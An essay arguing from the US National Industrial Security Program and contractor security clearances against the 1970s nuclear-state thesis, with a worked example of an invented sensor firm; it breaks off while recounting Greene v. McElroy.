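# Cleared US defense contractors as evidence that private firms can keep state secrets within a democracy

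## The nuclear-state thesis and the contractor counterexample

Private companies do much of the US government's secret work. They design its weapons, build its satellites and write software for its intelligence agencies. To do this, they receive information that the government has classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret and that they may not disclose. They receive it under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which a presidential order created in 1993 to replace the separate programs of individual agencies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense, clears and inspects most of the companies. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the audit office of Congress, DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of federal classified contracts. A large company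 can have many facilities, so the number of companies is lower, though still in the thousands.

The United States trusts private contractors with state secrets, yet it also holds elections that incumbents lose, its courts rule against federal agencies, and its newspapers print things that officials would rather hide. In the 1970s, several writers on nuclear power argued that securing nuclear technology, above all plutonium, pushes a society toward authoritarian control. If this claim, known as the nuclear-state thesis, also applies to dangerous secrets, it gives reason to expect this combination to be unstable, and the cleared contractor is an anomaly.

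Officials classify information by the harm they expect its disclosure to do to national security. Confidential means damage, Secret means serious damage, and Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage. To read a classified document, a person needs a personnel clearance, which is the government's decision that this individual may have access up to a certain level, and a need-to-know, which means that their work requires that document. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines gets no access to satellite designs. The company also needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the firm itself, as a legal entity, may have access. That decision depends on matters such as who owns and runs the firm. A company with a facility clearance is called a cleared contractor.

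### The thesis and its versions

Denis Hayes, an American environmentalist, put the thesis very bluntly. In *Rays of Hope* (1977) Hayes wrote that more nuclear plants "must lead society toward authoritarianism", and that perhaps only a totalitarian state could safely make nuclear power its main source of energy. The political theorist Langdon Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, quoted the passage and asked what kind of claim it was. (The essay first appeared in 1980; the 1986 text is a reprint.)

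Winner found that people who call a technology political in itself may mean one of two things. In the strong version, the technology requires certain social conditions to work, much as a car requires wheels. The necessity is practical, not logical. In the weak version, the technology is strongly compatible with a certain kind of politics but doesn't require it. Advocates of solar power, for instance, thought it suited a democratic society but did not think it needed one to work.

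Winner also separated conditions inside a technical system from conditions outside it. A ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew, but that is no reason for its home country to be governed the same way. Winner's clearest case was the atom bomb. It needs a rigid chain of command under any regime, so its internal politics must be authoritarian. A democracy that has the bomb must try to stop those habits of command from spreading to the rest of public life.

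Cleared contractors raise the same problem on a larger scale, and Winner doubted that undemocratic practices inside an organization could be kept from affecting politics outside it. Americans, he wrote, had long assumed that "democracy stops at the factory gates" and that this did no harm to democracy elsewhere. As evidence against this assumption, he cited a study of American business leaders, who were impatient with democratic procedure and inclined to see the corporation as a model for the state. He acknowledged that the study was far from conclusive.

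Winner's position on nuclear power is less clear. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Does Energy Have Politics?* (2026), an essay on reading Winner today, treats nuclear power, like the bomb, as a case of strong determinism. Winner himself was more careful. He conceded that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense, but wrote that once the plants are running, arguments for adapting society to them "pop up as spontaneously as flowers in the spring". The claim that plants create pressure to adapt is weaker than Hayes's "must" and harder to refute, since a society can feel that pressure for a long time and still resist it.

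### How a plutonium economy was supposed to end in martial law

Winner took the content of that pressure from *Policing Plutonium* (1975), Russell Ayres's legal study in a Harvard law journal. A few months earlier, Environmental Action had already told its readers, in the headline of *Plutonium recycle or civil liberties?* (1974), that they could not have both. Ayres worked out the steps of the argument.

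Ayres began with plutonium, which a reactor makes as it runs. The plutonium sits in the spent fuel among waste so radioactive that anyone moving it needs massive lead containers. American utilities were leaving it there, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted to let them recycle it, which meant separating the plutonium chemically, mixing it with uranium and burning the mixture in ordinary reactors. Separation removes the radiation that deters thieves, so one person or a few could carry off the plutonium in an airtight container. Recycling would also create new opportunities for theft on the way to the fuel plants, inside them, on the way to the reactors, and in storage there. The methods for building a crude bomb were public by then, so Ayres thought only the lack of plutonium kept a private group from setting off an explosion of up to a kiloton.

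The industry's own workers would feel the consequences first. Until then the main safeguard had been bookkeeping, which compares the material that should be present with what is actually there. The AEC tolerated an error of 0.5 percent for plutonium, and a patient employee could collect enough for a bomb without exceeding it. Operators would therefore have to assess their employees as well as account for their material. A 1974 amendment had already authorized the AEC to have the "character, associations, and loyalty" of plutonium workers investigated. Ayres cited the Kerr-McGee plant in Cimarron, Oklahoma, as an example of where such inquiries can lead. Workers there had to take lie-detector tests, in which they were asked whether they had talked to reporters, belonged to the union, taken part in anti-nuclear activities or had an affair with another employee. The company moved those who refused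 to menial jobs.

Vetting does nothing about outsiders. A report to the AEC, the Rosenbaum Report, proposed that plants prepare for an attack by fifteen highly trained men, up to three of them insiders, and it called infiltration of suspect groups the most important part of the intelligence effort. Ayres looked for law that would restrain this and found little. The Supreme Court allowed almost unlimited use of informers. Judges had refused none of the 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971 and five of the 860 in 1972. A federal district court had even approved wiretaps without a warrant on an American group, the Jewish Defense League, because the Soviet government had threatened to retaliate against Americans in Moscow. (An appeals court reversed that ruling later in 1975, so the courts were not quite as pliable as Ayres feared.)

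Ayres thought the worst would come after a successful theft. Well-wrapped plutonium is hard to detect from a distance, so searchers would have to go into houses and open cars. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a 1967 case about building inspections, the Supreme Court had accepted area-wide inspection warrants without evidence against any particular home. Ayres thought judges would stretch that precedent to cover a citywide hunt for a bomb. He expected curfews, troops and military detention to follow, and brutal interrogations if the thieves gave the government only a few hours.

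The argument is forceful because each step looks defensible when compared with the destruction of a city. Before recycling starts, a legislature can weigh the value of the fuel against the loss of liberty. Afterwards, a judge sees one request at a time, and wrongly refusing it could be catastrophic, while wrongly approving it adds only one more intrusion. Ayres saw no date at which this pressure would end, because plutonium has a half-life of 24,400 years. He proposed requiring the government to assess the effect on civil liberties before it licensed recycling, and he doubted that recycling could pass the assessment.

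Ayres also conceded that private nuclear companies had operated under safeguards for two decades without any serious threat to civil liberties. He replied that everyone agreed those safeguards were too weak for recycling.

### Jungk's nuclear state, and the plutonium economy that did not come

The journalist Robert Jungk coined the term *Atomstaat*, or nuclear state, in February 1977 at a rally against the planned reactor at Brokdorf in West Germany, and published a book with that title the same year. *Robert Jungk's Stand Against Nuclear Energy*, a sympathetic account by the Robert Jungk Bibliothek, the library named after him, summarizes an argument that is broader and looser than Ayres's and does not depend on a theft. Jungk argued that radioactive processes, once started, need careful control for thousands of years, and that with enough plants and waste sites, the habit of surveillance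 would permanently mark political life. He expected governments to join public and private data banks into a single warning system covering their citizens.

Jungk cited cases as well as making forecasts. Workers at the French reprocessing plant at La Hague seemed to him to have sacrificed their freedom of speech along with their health. In West Germany, the secret service bugged Klaus Traube, a manager at the company in charge of the Kalkar fast breeder reactor, because it suspected him of passing secrets to sympathizers of terrorists. The Traube affair is good evidence that a democracy will spy on nuclear insiders, but weaker evidence that plutonium was the cause, because West Germany was fighting the Red Army Faction at the time, and Jungk himself wrote of a "double stimulus of terrorism and atomic anxiety". The bugging was also illegal, and it became public.

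The debate had assumed a large nuclear industry, but within a few years the forecasts shrank. Early projections for the United States had some 2,000 reactors and more than a million plutonium workers by 2020. *The Non-State Adversary* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1977), a study for Congress, estimated that at most 20,000 fuel-cycle jobs would require a clearance in 2000. *The Setting* (1981), the introduction to a New York University law review symposium, still called the industry's premium on security "inherently hostile" to American civil liberties. But in the same issue, *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency* (Barton, 1981) observed that high interest rates, regulatory delays and slower growth in energy demand had held nuclear power back. Barton thought that for at least the next decade the danger to liberty would come from terrorists with material from a weapons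 program or from abroad, and no longer from plutonium recycling.

The United States never developed the commercial plutonium economy that Hayes and Ayres wrote about, so its survival as a democracy is very weak evidence for or against their argument. Better evidence has to come from something else that is dangerous to lose and that a democracy has guarded on a large scale for a long time.

### The counterargument

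Classified information in private hands looks like such a case. The argument from it runs as follows.

1. The nuclear-state thesis rests on a general claim: when the loss of something would do very great harm, a society can protect it only by measures that spread beyond the people who handle it and end in authoritarian control.
2. Some classified information is of this kind.
3. For decades the United States has entrusted such information to private companies and has protected it by vetting, inspections and penalties.
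4. These measures have stayed within bounds. They fall on people who agreed to them, outside bodies can review them, and everyone else goes on voting, publishing and suing as before.
5. The companies have kept the information secret well enough to prevent the very great harm.
6. So a society can protect such a thing without authoritarian control, and the general claim is false.

The argument in this full form is a reconstruction. The closest early argument is the second of three positions that the Office of Technology Assessment pieced together in 1977 from the public statements of industry representatives, officials, scientists and lawyers. People who held this position pointed out that military and commercial nuclear operators had run safeguards programs successfully for decades, and they regarded a plutonium economy as an expansion of that work. They argued that nobody had to take a job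 that required a clearance, that legislation could spell out whom the intelligence agencies might watch and how, and that a theft of plutonium would bring the same response as a theft of nerve gas. Defense contractors in general are not part of this version, and the NISP did not yet exist. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg later made a related argument about the whole Cold War state, which he believed had avoided becoming a "garrison state".

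Hayes's side had answers to the 1977 version of the counterargument that also apply to contractors. It granted that society already screened some workers and guarded some shipments, but held that plutonium would require a different kind of security: more intense, permanent, and directed at more people outside the industry. This distinction challenges premise 2. A stolen radar design may erode a country's military advantage over ten years, while stolen plutonium could lead to the destruction of a city within a week. If only the second kind of loss sets off Ayres's sequence, decades of well-guarded radar designs are irrelevant, and the counterargument has to rest on the most dangerous secrets that contractors hold.

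Even a sound version of the counterexample would refute less than it might seem to. The politics of coal, which 4TU.Ethics and Technology describe, offer a parallel. Timothy Mitchell's *Carbon Democracy* (2011) traced modern mass democracy to coal, because miners and railway workers could shut down an economy and so win the vote and the right to strike. Victor Seow then studied Fushun, a Chinese coal city that imperial Japan, the Nationalists and the Communists controlled in turn. All three relied on coal, but no such democracy resulted. These cases refute the claim that coal always brings democracy, but not the claim that it helped democracy along in Europe and North America. Similarly, contractors could at most refute the "must" in Hayes's claim. Winner's claim of a pressure would survive, and one would have to look for that pressure in the details of how the system treats people.

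### Five tests of bounded secrecy

Evidence can settle only premises 4 and 5, and testing them requires a standard. Secrecy is *bounded* if the law limits what it covers, whom it binds and who can review it, and leaves everyone else free. To be both bounded and effective, a system of secrecy has to pass five tests.

1. Limited scope. Rules that people can read determine what counts as secret, and whatever falls outside them is open.
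2. Consent and exit. The restrictions bind those who accepted them, and people can refuse or leave without punishment.
3. Independent review. Someone outside the agency that keeps the secrets, such as a court or a legislature, can examine its decisions and change them.
4. Freedom of outsiders. People who never agreed to anything can speak, organize, publish and go about their lives without vetting or surveillance.
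5. Secrets actually kept. The information stays out of the hands of those it would help to do harm.

Most of these correspond to a specific fear in Ayres. The wiretap figures concern independent review that exists on paper but in which almost no requests are refused. The lie-detector tests at Cimarron concern consent, because a worker who must choose between intrusive questions and a menial job has agreed to the questions only in a weak sense. Exit is also limited in the contractor system, because a person who leaves a cleared job is no longer vetted but must still keep secret what he or she learned.

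The freedom of outsiders is the test most central to the thesis. Ayres worried most that potential thieves would hide their identities, so that everyone would become a suspect. This test is also the easiest to pass in quiet times. Supporters of the first 1977 position, that a plutonium economy would jeopardize free society, expected legislators to write good protections at the start and the public to demand their removal after the first serious incident. Barton added that emergency measures leave precedents in official habit and sometimes in case law. The years just after a major loss therefore matter most for this test.

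Unlike the first four tests, the fifth concerns security rather than liberty. The nuclear-state thesis holds that if a society secures the dangerous thing, it becomes authoritarian, so a counterexample must be a society that secures it without becoming authoritarian. If the contractor system passed the first four tests perfectly but foreign services could read its files at will, Hayes could accept this, since he would have predicted that a free society would fail to secure its secrets. A system that kept its secrets by watching everyone would not be a counterexample either, because it would confirm the thesis. The contractor record therefore has to pass all five tests over the same years and for the same information.

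Perfection cannot be the standard for keeping secrets, since Ayres himself thought that no safeguards, however restrictive, would stop every theft. The third position of 1977 offers a more useful standard. Its holders argued that anyone who aims at zero risk will be driven to intolerable methods, and that a free society should knowingly accept a small risk of loss to avoid them. The acceptable risk depends on how much damage a single loss can do. Losing enough plutonium for one bomb is too much, whereas a country can absorb the leak of all but a few military secrets and change the design.

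Success is also harder to measure in protecting information than in protecting plutonium. Missing plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, at least above the 0.5 percent, but a copied file leaves the original in place, and the owner may not learn of the loss for years. DCSA documented 815 security violations at contractors in fiscal year 2025, but GAO defines these as breaches of the rules that could reasonably result in loss or compromise, so the figure is not a count of secrets actually lost. The true number of violations is probably higher, because GAO also found that DCSA carries out less than 40 percent of its required inspections.

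## How a company gets and keeps a facility clearance

Before the NISP, according to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), some 21 agencies imposed their own security rules on contractors, and two contracts could require different safes for the same kind of document. In April 1990 President George H. W. Bush told the National Security Council to explore a single program, which led to Executive Order 12829 in January 1993. The Defense Department issued the detailed requirements as a manual in 1995. In December 2020 it published them as a federal regulation, the NISPOM rule, which took effect in February 2021. (The rule's current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), has the same title as the notice that published it.)

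The rule still applies to a company only if a contract or agreement requires the company to follow it, even though the rule has changed from a manual to a regulation. The process therefore begins with government work.

### Sponsors and eligibility

A company cannot apply for a facility clearance itself. It needs a sponsor, which can be a federal agency or a cleared company that wants to subcontract part of its classified work. The sponsor has to show that the work requires access to classified information. If bidders need that access to prepare their bids, sponsorship can begin at that stage. Otherwise the agency sponsors only the winner, so DCSA does not have to process every bidder.

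After an award, the sponsor sends DCSA the statement of work, a written authorization from the contracting agency, and the form that sets out the contract's security requirements, according to older Department of Defense slides. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a jobs board for cleared workers, lists reasons a package can fail, including a missing authorization, an incorrect form, and a request that contradicts the form.

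The NISPOM rule also requires the company to exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, have a record of lawful conduct, and keep enough cleared staff to run its security. Two further conditions leave officials a lot of discretion: the company must not be under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to a degree the government judges inconsistent with the national interest, and it must not pose a risk the government judges unacceptable.

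Two smaller provisions tie clearances to actual work. A company may not use its clearance in advertising, except to recruit for jobs that require a clearance, and it may not request personnel clearances to build a reserve of cleared employees.

### The agreement, the owners and the key managers

The company signs a security agreement, the DD Form 441, with DCSA. It promises to follow the NISPOM rule and submit to inspections. Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice. The government pays for processing the facility clearance and vetting the employees, but the agreement does not oblige it to pay for anything else. A company that wants to recover the cost of its safes and guards has to negotiate repayment in its contracts.

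The company also discloses its foreign ties on a form called the SF 328. DCSA then decides whether a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to direct the company in a way that could expose classified information or harm the classified work. If so, the company stays ineligible until a legal arrangement contains the foreign influence. One question on the form covers any agreement with a foreign person, which includes ordinary business deals. An industry member of NISPPAC, the committee of officials and contractors that advises on the program, complained that answering this question takes months of internal coordination over irrelevant commercial arrangements (NISPPAC, March 2026 minutes).

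Next come the people who run the company, whom the rule calls key management personnel. Three of them always need a clearance at the level of the facility:

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility. This person must stay informed about its classified work and cannot delegate accountability for it to a subordinate.
- The facility security officer supervises the security measures from day to day.
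- The insider threat program senior official runs a program that gathers and reports signs that a cleared employee might misuse his or her access.

All three must normally be US citizens. One person can hold more than one of these posts, which matters in small companies.

The list also includes majority owners and anyone else who can influence the company's management or its classified contracts. DCSA may require these people to get clearances too, or it may let the board exclude them from classified information, so a director may not know what some of the company's engineers do. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution stating that the person does not need classified information, will not have it, and cannot adversely affect how the company performs its classified contracts.

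Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship and sends a welcome email, the company has 20 days to provide its documents and 45 days to submit the key managers' investigation requests and fingerprints. *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's primer on Cooley GO, also gives the 20-day deadline. According to a DCSA roadmap, the government must then decide on the managers' clearances, DCSA must complete its own assessment of the company, any foreign influence must be under control, and a DCSA representative must hold an orientation meeting. DCSA declines to estimate how long the process takes, and according to *Getting a Facility Clearance* no official average exists. DCSA can grant an interim clearance at its sole discretion while the investigations continue.

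### How the company learns what is secret

A clearance makes a company eligible to receive secrets, and the contract determines which ones it gets through the DD Form 254, the contract security classification specification. The form must identify the specific elements of the work that need protection, often by reference to a longer classification guide. The contracting agency writes this guidance and decides whether to accept any changes the company suggests.

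Only a government official with written authority can make the original decision to classify information. Contractor employees do derivative classification, which means carrying an existing classification over into new material. An engineer who puts a Secret range figure into a test report marks the report Secret, adds his or her name and cites the source of the classification.

A company that thinks a customer agency has classified something improperly can challenge the decision in writing. If the agency has not answered within 60 days, the company asks DCSA's parent department for help, and after 120 days it can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The rule forbids the government from punishing a company for a challenge. The panel is outside the contracting agency but still part of the executive branch, which keeps the secrets.

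The provision on a company's own ideas does more to limit secrecy. The government can classify something a contractor invents outside a classified contract only if the invention incorporates classified information the company already had access to, and the government owns at least part of the invention, controls it, or had it produced. A company that suspects its invention is classified must protect it while an agency decides. But work a company does independently, with its own money and without classified information, remains its own, even if it might be useful to a foreign military. An exception is Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, which the Department of Energy may classify even when a private party generated it.

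A contractor may not publish even unclassified information about a classified contract without prior review, including in brochures and reports to stockholders. It may normally disclose without asking that it won the contract, the contract's general subject and type, in most cases its total value, and whether the contractor will hire or dismiss people. If a newspaper prints a leaked secret, the contractor must keep protecting the information until the agency tells it otherwise.

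### Documents, rooms, networks, visits and subcontractors

A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval from DCSA to keep classified material on its premises. The Code of Federal Regulations then requires it to use approved safes, vaults or specially built open storage areas, and to check at the end of each working day that everything is locked. For Top Secret material, the company must also appoint an official to control it, take a yearly inventory, and normally number every copy and have two people present to destroy one. Companies must post notices that anyone entering or leaving may have their personal belongings searched, but they must limit the searches to buildings or areas where classified work is done. According to NISPPAC, companies have been able to approve their own open storage areas since January 2026 by following DCSA's procedures.

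A company may put classified files only on a computer system that the government has authorized. The company rates the system by how much harm a breach could do, chooses and installs the security controls, tests them and certifies the result. DCSA then decides whether to authorize the system. Afterwards the company must keep monitoring the system and its users, who agree that the results can be used as evidence against them in criminal or administrative proceedings. The company must also appoint an information system security manager, who needs a clearance for everything on the system.

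When a visit involves classified information, the host checks the visitor's identity and clearance. The person who will disclose the information decides whether the visitor has a need-to-know. For larger classified meetings, a government agency must approve the place, the announcement and everyone who attends.

Subcontractors need their own facility clearance before they receive anything classified, and their own approved storage if they will keep it. The prime contractor, the company that deals with the government directly, must have a clearance at least as high as theirs, even if it never sees the classified part. It bases the classification guidance for each subcontract on the guidance for its own contract. The prime contractor and the subcontractor must each report signs that the other cannot protect the information.

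### Reports, reviews and sanctions

The company must report changes in its own condition, such as a new owner, a new key manager or a looming bankruptcy. If it starts talks that could reasonably give a foreign investor effective control, it must report the talks as well as any deal. It must also report suspicious approaches to its cleared employees and adverse information about those employees, but not rumors. A 1967 appeals court ruling, *Becker v. Philco*, protects the company from defamation suits over reports that the government requires.

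When classified information may have leaked, the company must start an inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms a loss, a compromise or a suspected compromise, the company sends DCSA an initial report and later a final one. The final report includes the name of the person mainly responsible and a description of any disciplinary action.

The company also has a much broader duty to tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or "subversive activities" at any of its locations. This duty covers uncleared employees and buildings without classified work. This part of the rule comes closest to what Ayres feared, since an employee who never agreed to vetting could become the subject of a report.

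At least once a year the company inspects itself, and the senior management official certifies in writing that it has done so and corrected any problems it found. DCSA also conducts its own reviews. According to GAO, the baseline is every 12 months for facilities that may hold classified material or that operate under FOCI mitigation, and every 18 months for the rest, though DCSA can adjust the interval to the risk. DCSA falls far behind this schedule, as GAO's figure of less than 40 percent shows. One representative can review a small facility in a day if it has nothing classified on site. DCSA usually announces a visit but does not have to. Its inspectors may examine any area or container that the company controls, including containers not meant to hold classified material, but they are to avoid unnecessary intrusion into employees' personal belongings.

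A review ends in one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. If the rating is satisfactory or better, DCSA and the company agree by letter within 15 days on how to fix each vulnerability (a weakness that someone could exploit). An unsatisfactory rating leads to a formal compliance review within 30 days, and a marginal rating leads to one within 120 days. Many of the vulnerabilities inspectors find are procedural. Of the 1,032 open in September 2025, 42 percent concerned the company's procedures or its training and briefings.

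If a company cannot adequately protect classified information, DCSA can *invalidate* its clearance. The company then cannot bid for or receive new classified contracts, and it can continue existing ones only if the contracting agency agrees. Invalidation gives the company time to repair its security. If the company will not or cannot do so, DCSA can *revoke* the clearance, and the company has to return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. DCSA can also terminate the clearance of a company that is not at fault, because the government no longer needs it to have access. A company can also request termination itself.

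All of these sanctions work through the company's revenue, so their severity depends on how much of that revenue comes from classified contracts.

### Size, speed and cost

DCSA oversees facilities for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies, according to its page *National Industrial Security Program Oversight*. Most of the facilities hold nothing classified. GAO reports that at about 8,000 of them, employees see classified information only at government or other contractors' sites. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA had 329 industrial security staff in the field, or about one for every 38 facilities.

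The main public source on processing times is the data that DCSA presents to NISPPAC. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), an article on a news site for cleared workers, gives the time for the fastest 90 percent of industry cases. DCSA has since switched to averaging all cases, which produces higher figures, so the two figures in the table do not show a slowdown.

| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
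| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared facilities under DCSA | more than 12,500 | November 2024 | GAO |
| DCSA industrial security staff | 479 | fiscal 2025 | GAO |
| DCSA industrial security spending | $163.2 million | fiscal 2025 | GAO |
| Security reviews completed | 4,634 | fiscal 2025 | GAO |
| Secret clearance, fastest 90 percent | 156 days | first quarter of fiscal 2026 | ClearanceJobs |
| Secret clearance, average | 59 days to investigate, 117 to decide | 2026 | ClearanceJobs |
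| Authorizing a classified computer system, average | 64 days | March 2026 | NISPPAC |
| Industry's security costs | $1.41 billion | fiscal 2017 | Department of Defense |

The cost figure is old because the government suspended the survey behind it after 2017. DCSA had drawn a random sample from the 3,658 facilities with approved classified storage, and 1,038 responded. The Department of Defense used their responses to estimate the total cost, with an upper limit of $1.486 billion at 95 percent confidence. The largest facilities spent about $4.8 million each, and small businesses with classified storage spent $133,612 on average.

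The total is about 0.4 percent of the $331 billion that the Defense Department spent on contracts that year. The share must be higher for classified contracts alone, but the department does not know how much of the money went to them. The survey also left out facilities without storage, which are the majority, and it measured security costs, mostly labor, not the cost of waiting, which can be high. At the March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, a Defense Department official described an Air Force pilot program that sped up one step, admission to especially sensitive intelligence information, by 60 to 80 percent. The official valued the recovered working time at about $100 million a year.

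### A sensor firm with eight cleared people

Larkfield Sensors, an invented company with 60 employees, makes vibration sensors that detect wear in wind turbines and bridges. The Navy awards it a contract to adapt one of them to a submarine's pumps. The sensor is unclassified, but the pumps' noise levels are Secret because they would help an enemy find the submarine. Larkfield could bid without knowing those levels, so it has no clearance when it wins the contract.

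Eight people need Secret access: the chief executive, the operations manager, the network administrator and five engineers. The chief executive becomes the senior management official, and the operations manager takes the other two security posts. The two remaining directors don't need to know the submarine's noise levels, so the board passes a resolution excluding them from access to classified information.

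The Navy's contracting office sponsors Larkfield, and DCSA accepts the package. By day 20 after the welcome email, Larkfield has uploaded its corporate documents, the signed security agreement and the SF 328, on which it lists a sales agreement with a Danish turbine maker. DCSA finds no foreign control. By day 45, the chief executive and the operations manager have submitted their investigation requests and fingerprints. At the 2026 averages, the investigations and decisions take 176 days, so both receive their clearances around day 221. Suppose DCSA holds its orientation meeting in time and grants the facility clearance on day 230.

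The NISPOM rule lets a company submit other employees for clearance alongside its managers if they need access to bid or negotiate. Larkfield's engineers did not need that access, so in this example they and the network administrator apply only now and get their clearances around day 406. In the meantime, the firm has fitted out a locked room with an approved safe. The newly cleared network administrator applies for authorization of a single computer with no outside connection, and DCSA grants it after the average 64 days, around day 470. The engineers can then work on the pump data at their own office, fifteen months after the welcome email. Interim clearances could save several months. Larkfield might also save the cost of the computer by renting, since a pilot program created by a 2025 defense law lets small contractors do classified work on a service provider's systems.

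If DCSA keeps to its baseline, it first reviews Larkfield a year after granting the facility clearance, around day 595. A representative looks at the safe, the visitor records and the firm's self-inspection report, and talks to the engineers, while a colleague checks the computer. They find that one engineer has missed the yearly refresher training and another has not reported a holiday abroad. Larkfield gets a satisfactory rating and explains in writing how it has fixed both problems.

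These rules do not affect most of the company. The other 52 employees do not have to fill in a security questionnaire or report their travel. The insider threat program does not cover them, because the rule defines an insider as a cleared person with access. Larkfield still sells its turbine sensors under the same export law as any other manufacturer, and DCSA has no say in their design. Its engineers can publish papers on bridge vibrations, but they need the Navy's approval for a paper on the pump project, even for its unclassified parts. If an engineer without access invents a better sensor at the company's expense, the Navy cannot classify it. But an idea from one of the five employees who know the pump data might incorporate that data, and Larkfield would then have to protect the idea and ask the Navy whether it is classified.

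Some of the rules apply beyond the eight. Inspectors may open cabinets anywhere in the building, and all 60 employees must report suspected subversion to the FBI. Ownership is the larger exception because it concerns the whole firm. If the Danish customer offers to buy half of Larkfield, the firm has to report the negotiations, even though the buyer wants only the turbine business. This is one reason some companies set up a separate subsidiary for government work, a practice Cooley GO describes. DCSA processes parent and subsidiary separately, and the parent may not need its own clearance.

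## How contractor employees are vetted and what they can contest

The eight people at Larkfield Sensors who will see the Navy's pump data each need a personnel clearance. To get one, they must let the government look into their debts, relatives and past. An engineer who is denied one may lose the job that required it. Two of the five tests, consent and independent review, therefore depend on what the government may ask and what an employee can do about a wrong decision.

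### From the employer's request to the decision

People cannot apply for a personnel clearance themselves; an employer must request it for them. Under the NISPOM rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the employer must first determine that the person needs access to perform a classified contract. It can also request a clearance for a candidate who has accepted a written job offer and will start within 45 days of getting the clearance.

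The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, the SF 86, about past addresses and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, debts, arrests, drug use and some kinds of psychological treatment. A knowingly false answer is a crime. The company's security officer checks that the form is complete but may not share its contents within the company or use them for anything else. Otherwise an employer could learn about a worker's bankruptcy by requesting a clearance.

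DCSA conducts about 95 percent of the federal government's background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). For a Secret clearance, investigators rely mostly on automated checks of criminal, credit and other records. For Top Secret, they usually also interview the applicant and people who know them. Agencies with a polygraph policy, mainly intelligence agencies, may also require a lie-detector test, but an ordinary Secret clearance does not involve one.

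Adjudicators at DCSA then compare the results with 13 guidelines on matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, drugs and criminal conduct. When they find a problem, they also consider the person's age at the time, how long ago it happened and what has changed since. Under the guidelines, they must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. If they approve, the employee signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government and can start the classified work.

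Finances are the most common reason contractor employees are denied clearances. Jones, in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article on a jobs board for cleared workers, found only one public breakdown of these denials, a 2017 letter from DCSA's predecessor to Congress. Of 486 denials, 378 cited finances, 102 personal conduct (which includes lying on the form), 66 drug use and 33 foreign influence. Allegiance to the United States does not appear on the list. Mental illness is almost never the sole reason for losing or being denied a clearance. From 2012 to 2018, the Defense Department took about 2.4 million clearance actions and denied or revoked 12 clearances on psychological grounds alone.

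Applicants can often start work before the investigation ends. A DCSA official said in NISPPAC's *Transcript of the 74th Meeting* (2025) that 90 percent of new cases got a decision on interim access, on average within 7 to 10 days, while a full Top Secret case took 243 days. (GAO found that the official figures for 2020 to 2024 understated the waits.) But DCSA's predecessor had given interim access to 165 of the 486 people it later denied, and 151 of them had undisclosed problems that the first checks had missed. The government can also withdraw interim access when something turns up, and the employee cannot appeal.

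### The citizenship rule

Only US citizens can get a personnel clearance, so even long-term permanent residents do not qualify. The company has to see original or certified proof of citizenship.

The one exception is the *limited access authorization*. DCSA may grant it to a foreign national with unique or unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs, if no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available and a senior official of the contracting agency approves. It never covers Top Secret information, Restricted Data, intelligence or communications security, and it covers other material only if the government may release that material to the person's home country. Foreign nationals cannot get interim access. AI labs recruit worldwide, so the limits on foreign nationals may be a bigger problem for them than the questionnaire.

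### Vetting that does not stop

The government used to reinvestigate people every five or ten years, so a new debt or arrest in between might go unnoticed. In 2018 it began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which replaces these reviews with *continuous vetting*. Automated systems check records throughout a person's eligibility and alert DCSA when something new appears. Employees must also report certain events themselves, including foreign travel.

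The checks are still expanding. At the March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, DCSA said it is enrolling contractor employees in Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints and reports any new arrest. DCSA is starting with people whose fingerprints it has taken since May 2018 and plans to enroll everyone else later. In February it also gave 2,500 people a new questionnaire, which will eventually replace the SF 86, for their five-year updates.

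An alert can harm an employee without a formal denial or revocation, and the employee then has no decision to appeal. An industry representative described employees whose unresolved alerts had delayed their move to a new position or program (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). According to ClearanceJobs, some of them continue to work in trusted positions while they wait, and companies have no reliable timeline for when DCSA will settle such cases.

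The number of contractor employees under this system is uncertain. ClearanceJobs reports that 814,000 had clearance eligibility in fiscal 2017, of whom 743,000 had access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million* gives about 1 million contractors in October 2013, or a fifth of all cleared people. DCSA (2025) gives a more recent figure of about 4 million people under continuous vetting, but this combines contractors with federal employees. If contractors still make up a fifth, they number roughly 800,000, or about one in 200 American workers. According to GAO, DCSA spends $1.2 to $1.3 billion a year vetting all these people, in government and industry. That is about eight times what it spends on overseeing companies.

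### Greene and the right to face an accuser

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of Engineering and Research Corporation, which made equipment for the armed forces. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the company's contracts required it to keep people without clearances off its premises. Officials accused Greene of associating with Communists and visiting Soviet diplomats. Greene replied that the suspect friends had been his former wife's and that he had gone to the Soviet embassy on business. A review board restored his clearance in 1952, but the Secretary of the Navy revoked it in 1953, and the company dismissed him. He could not find another job as an aeronautical engineer and worked instead as an architectural draftsman at about a quarter of his old salary.

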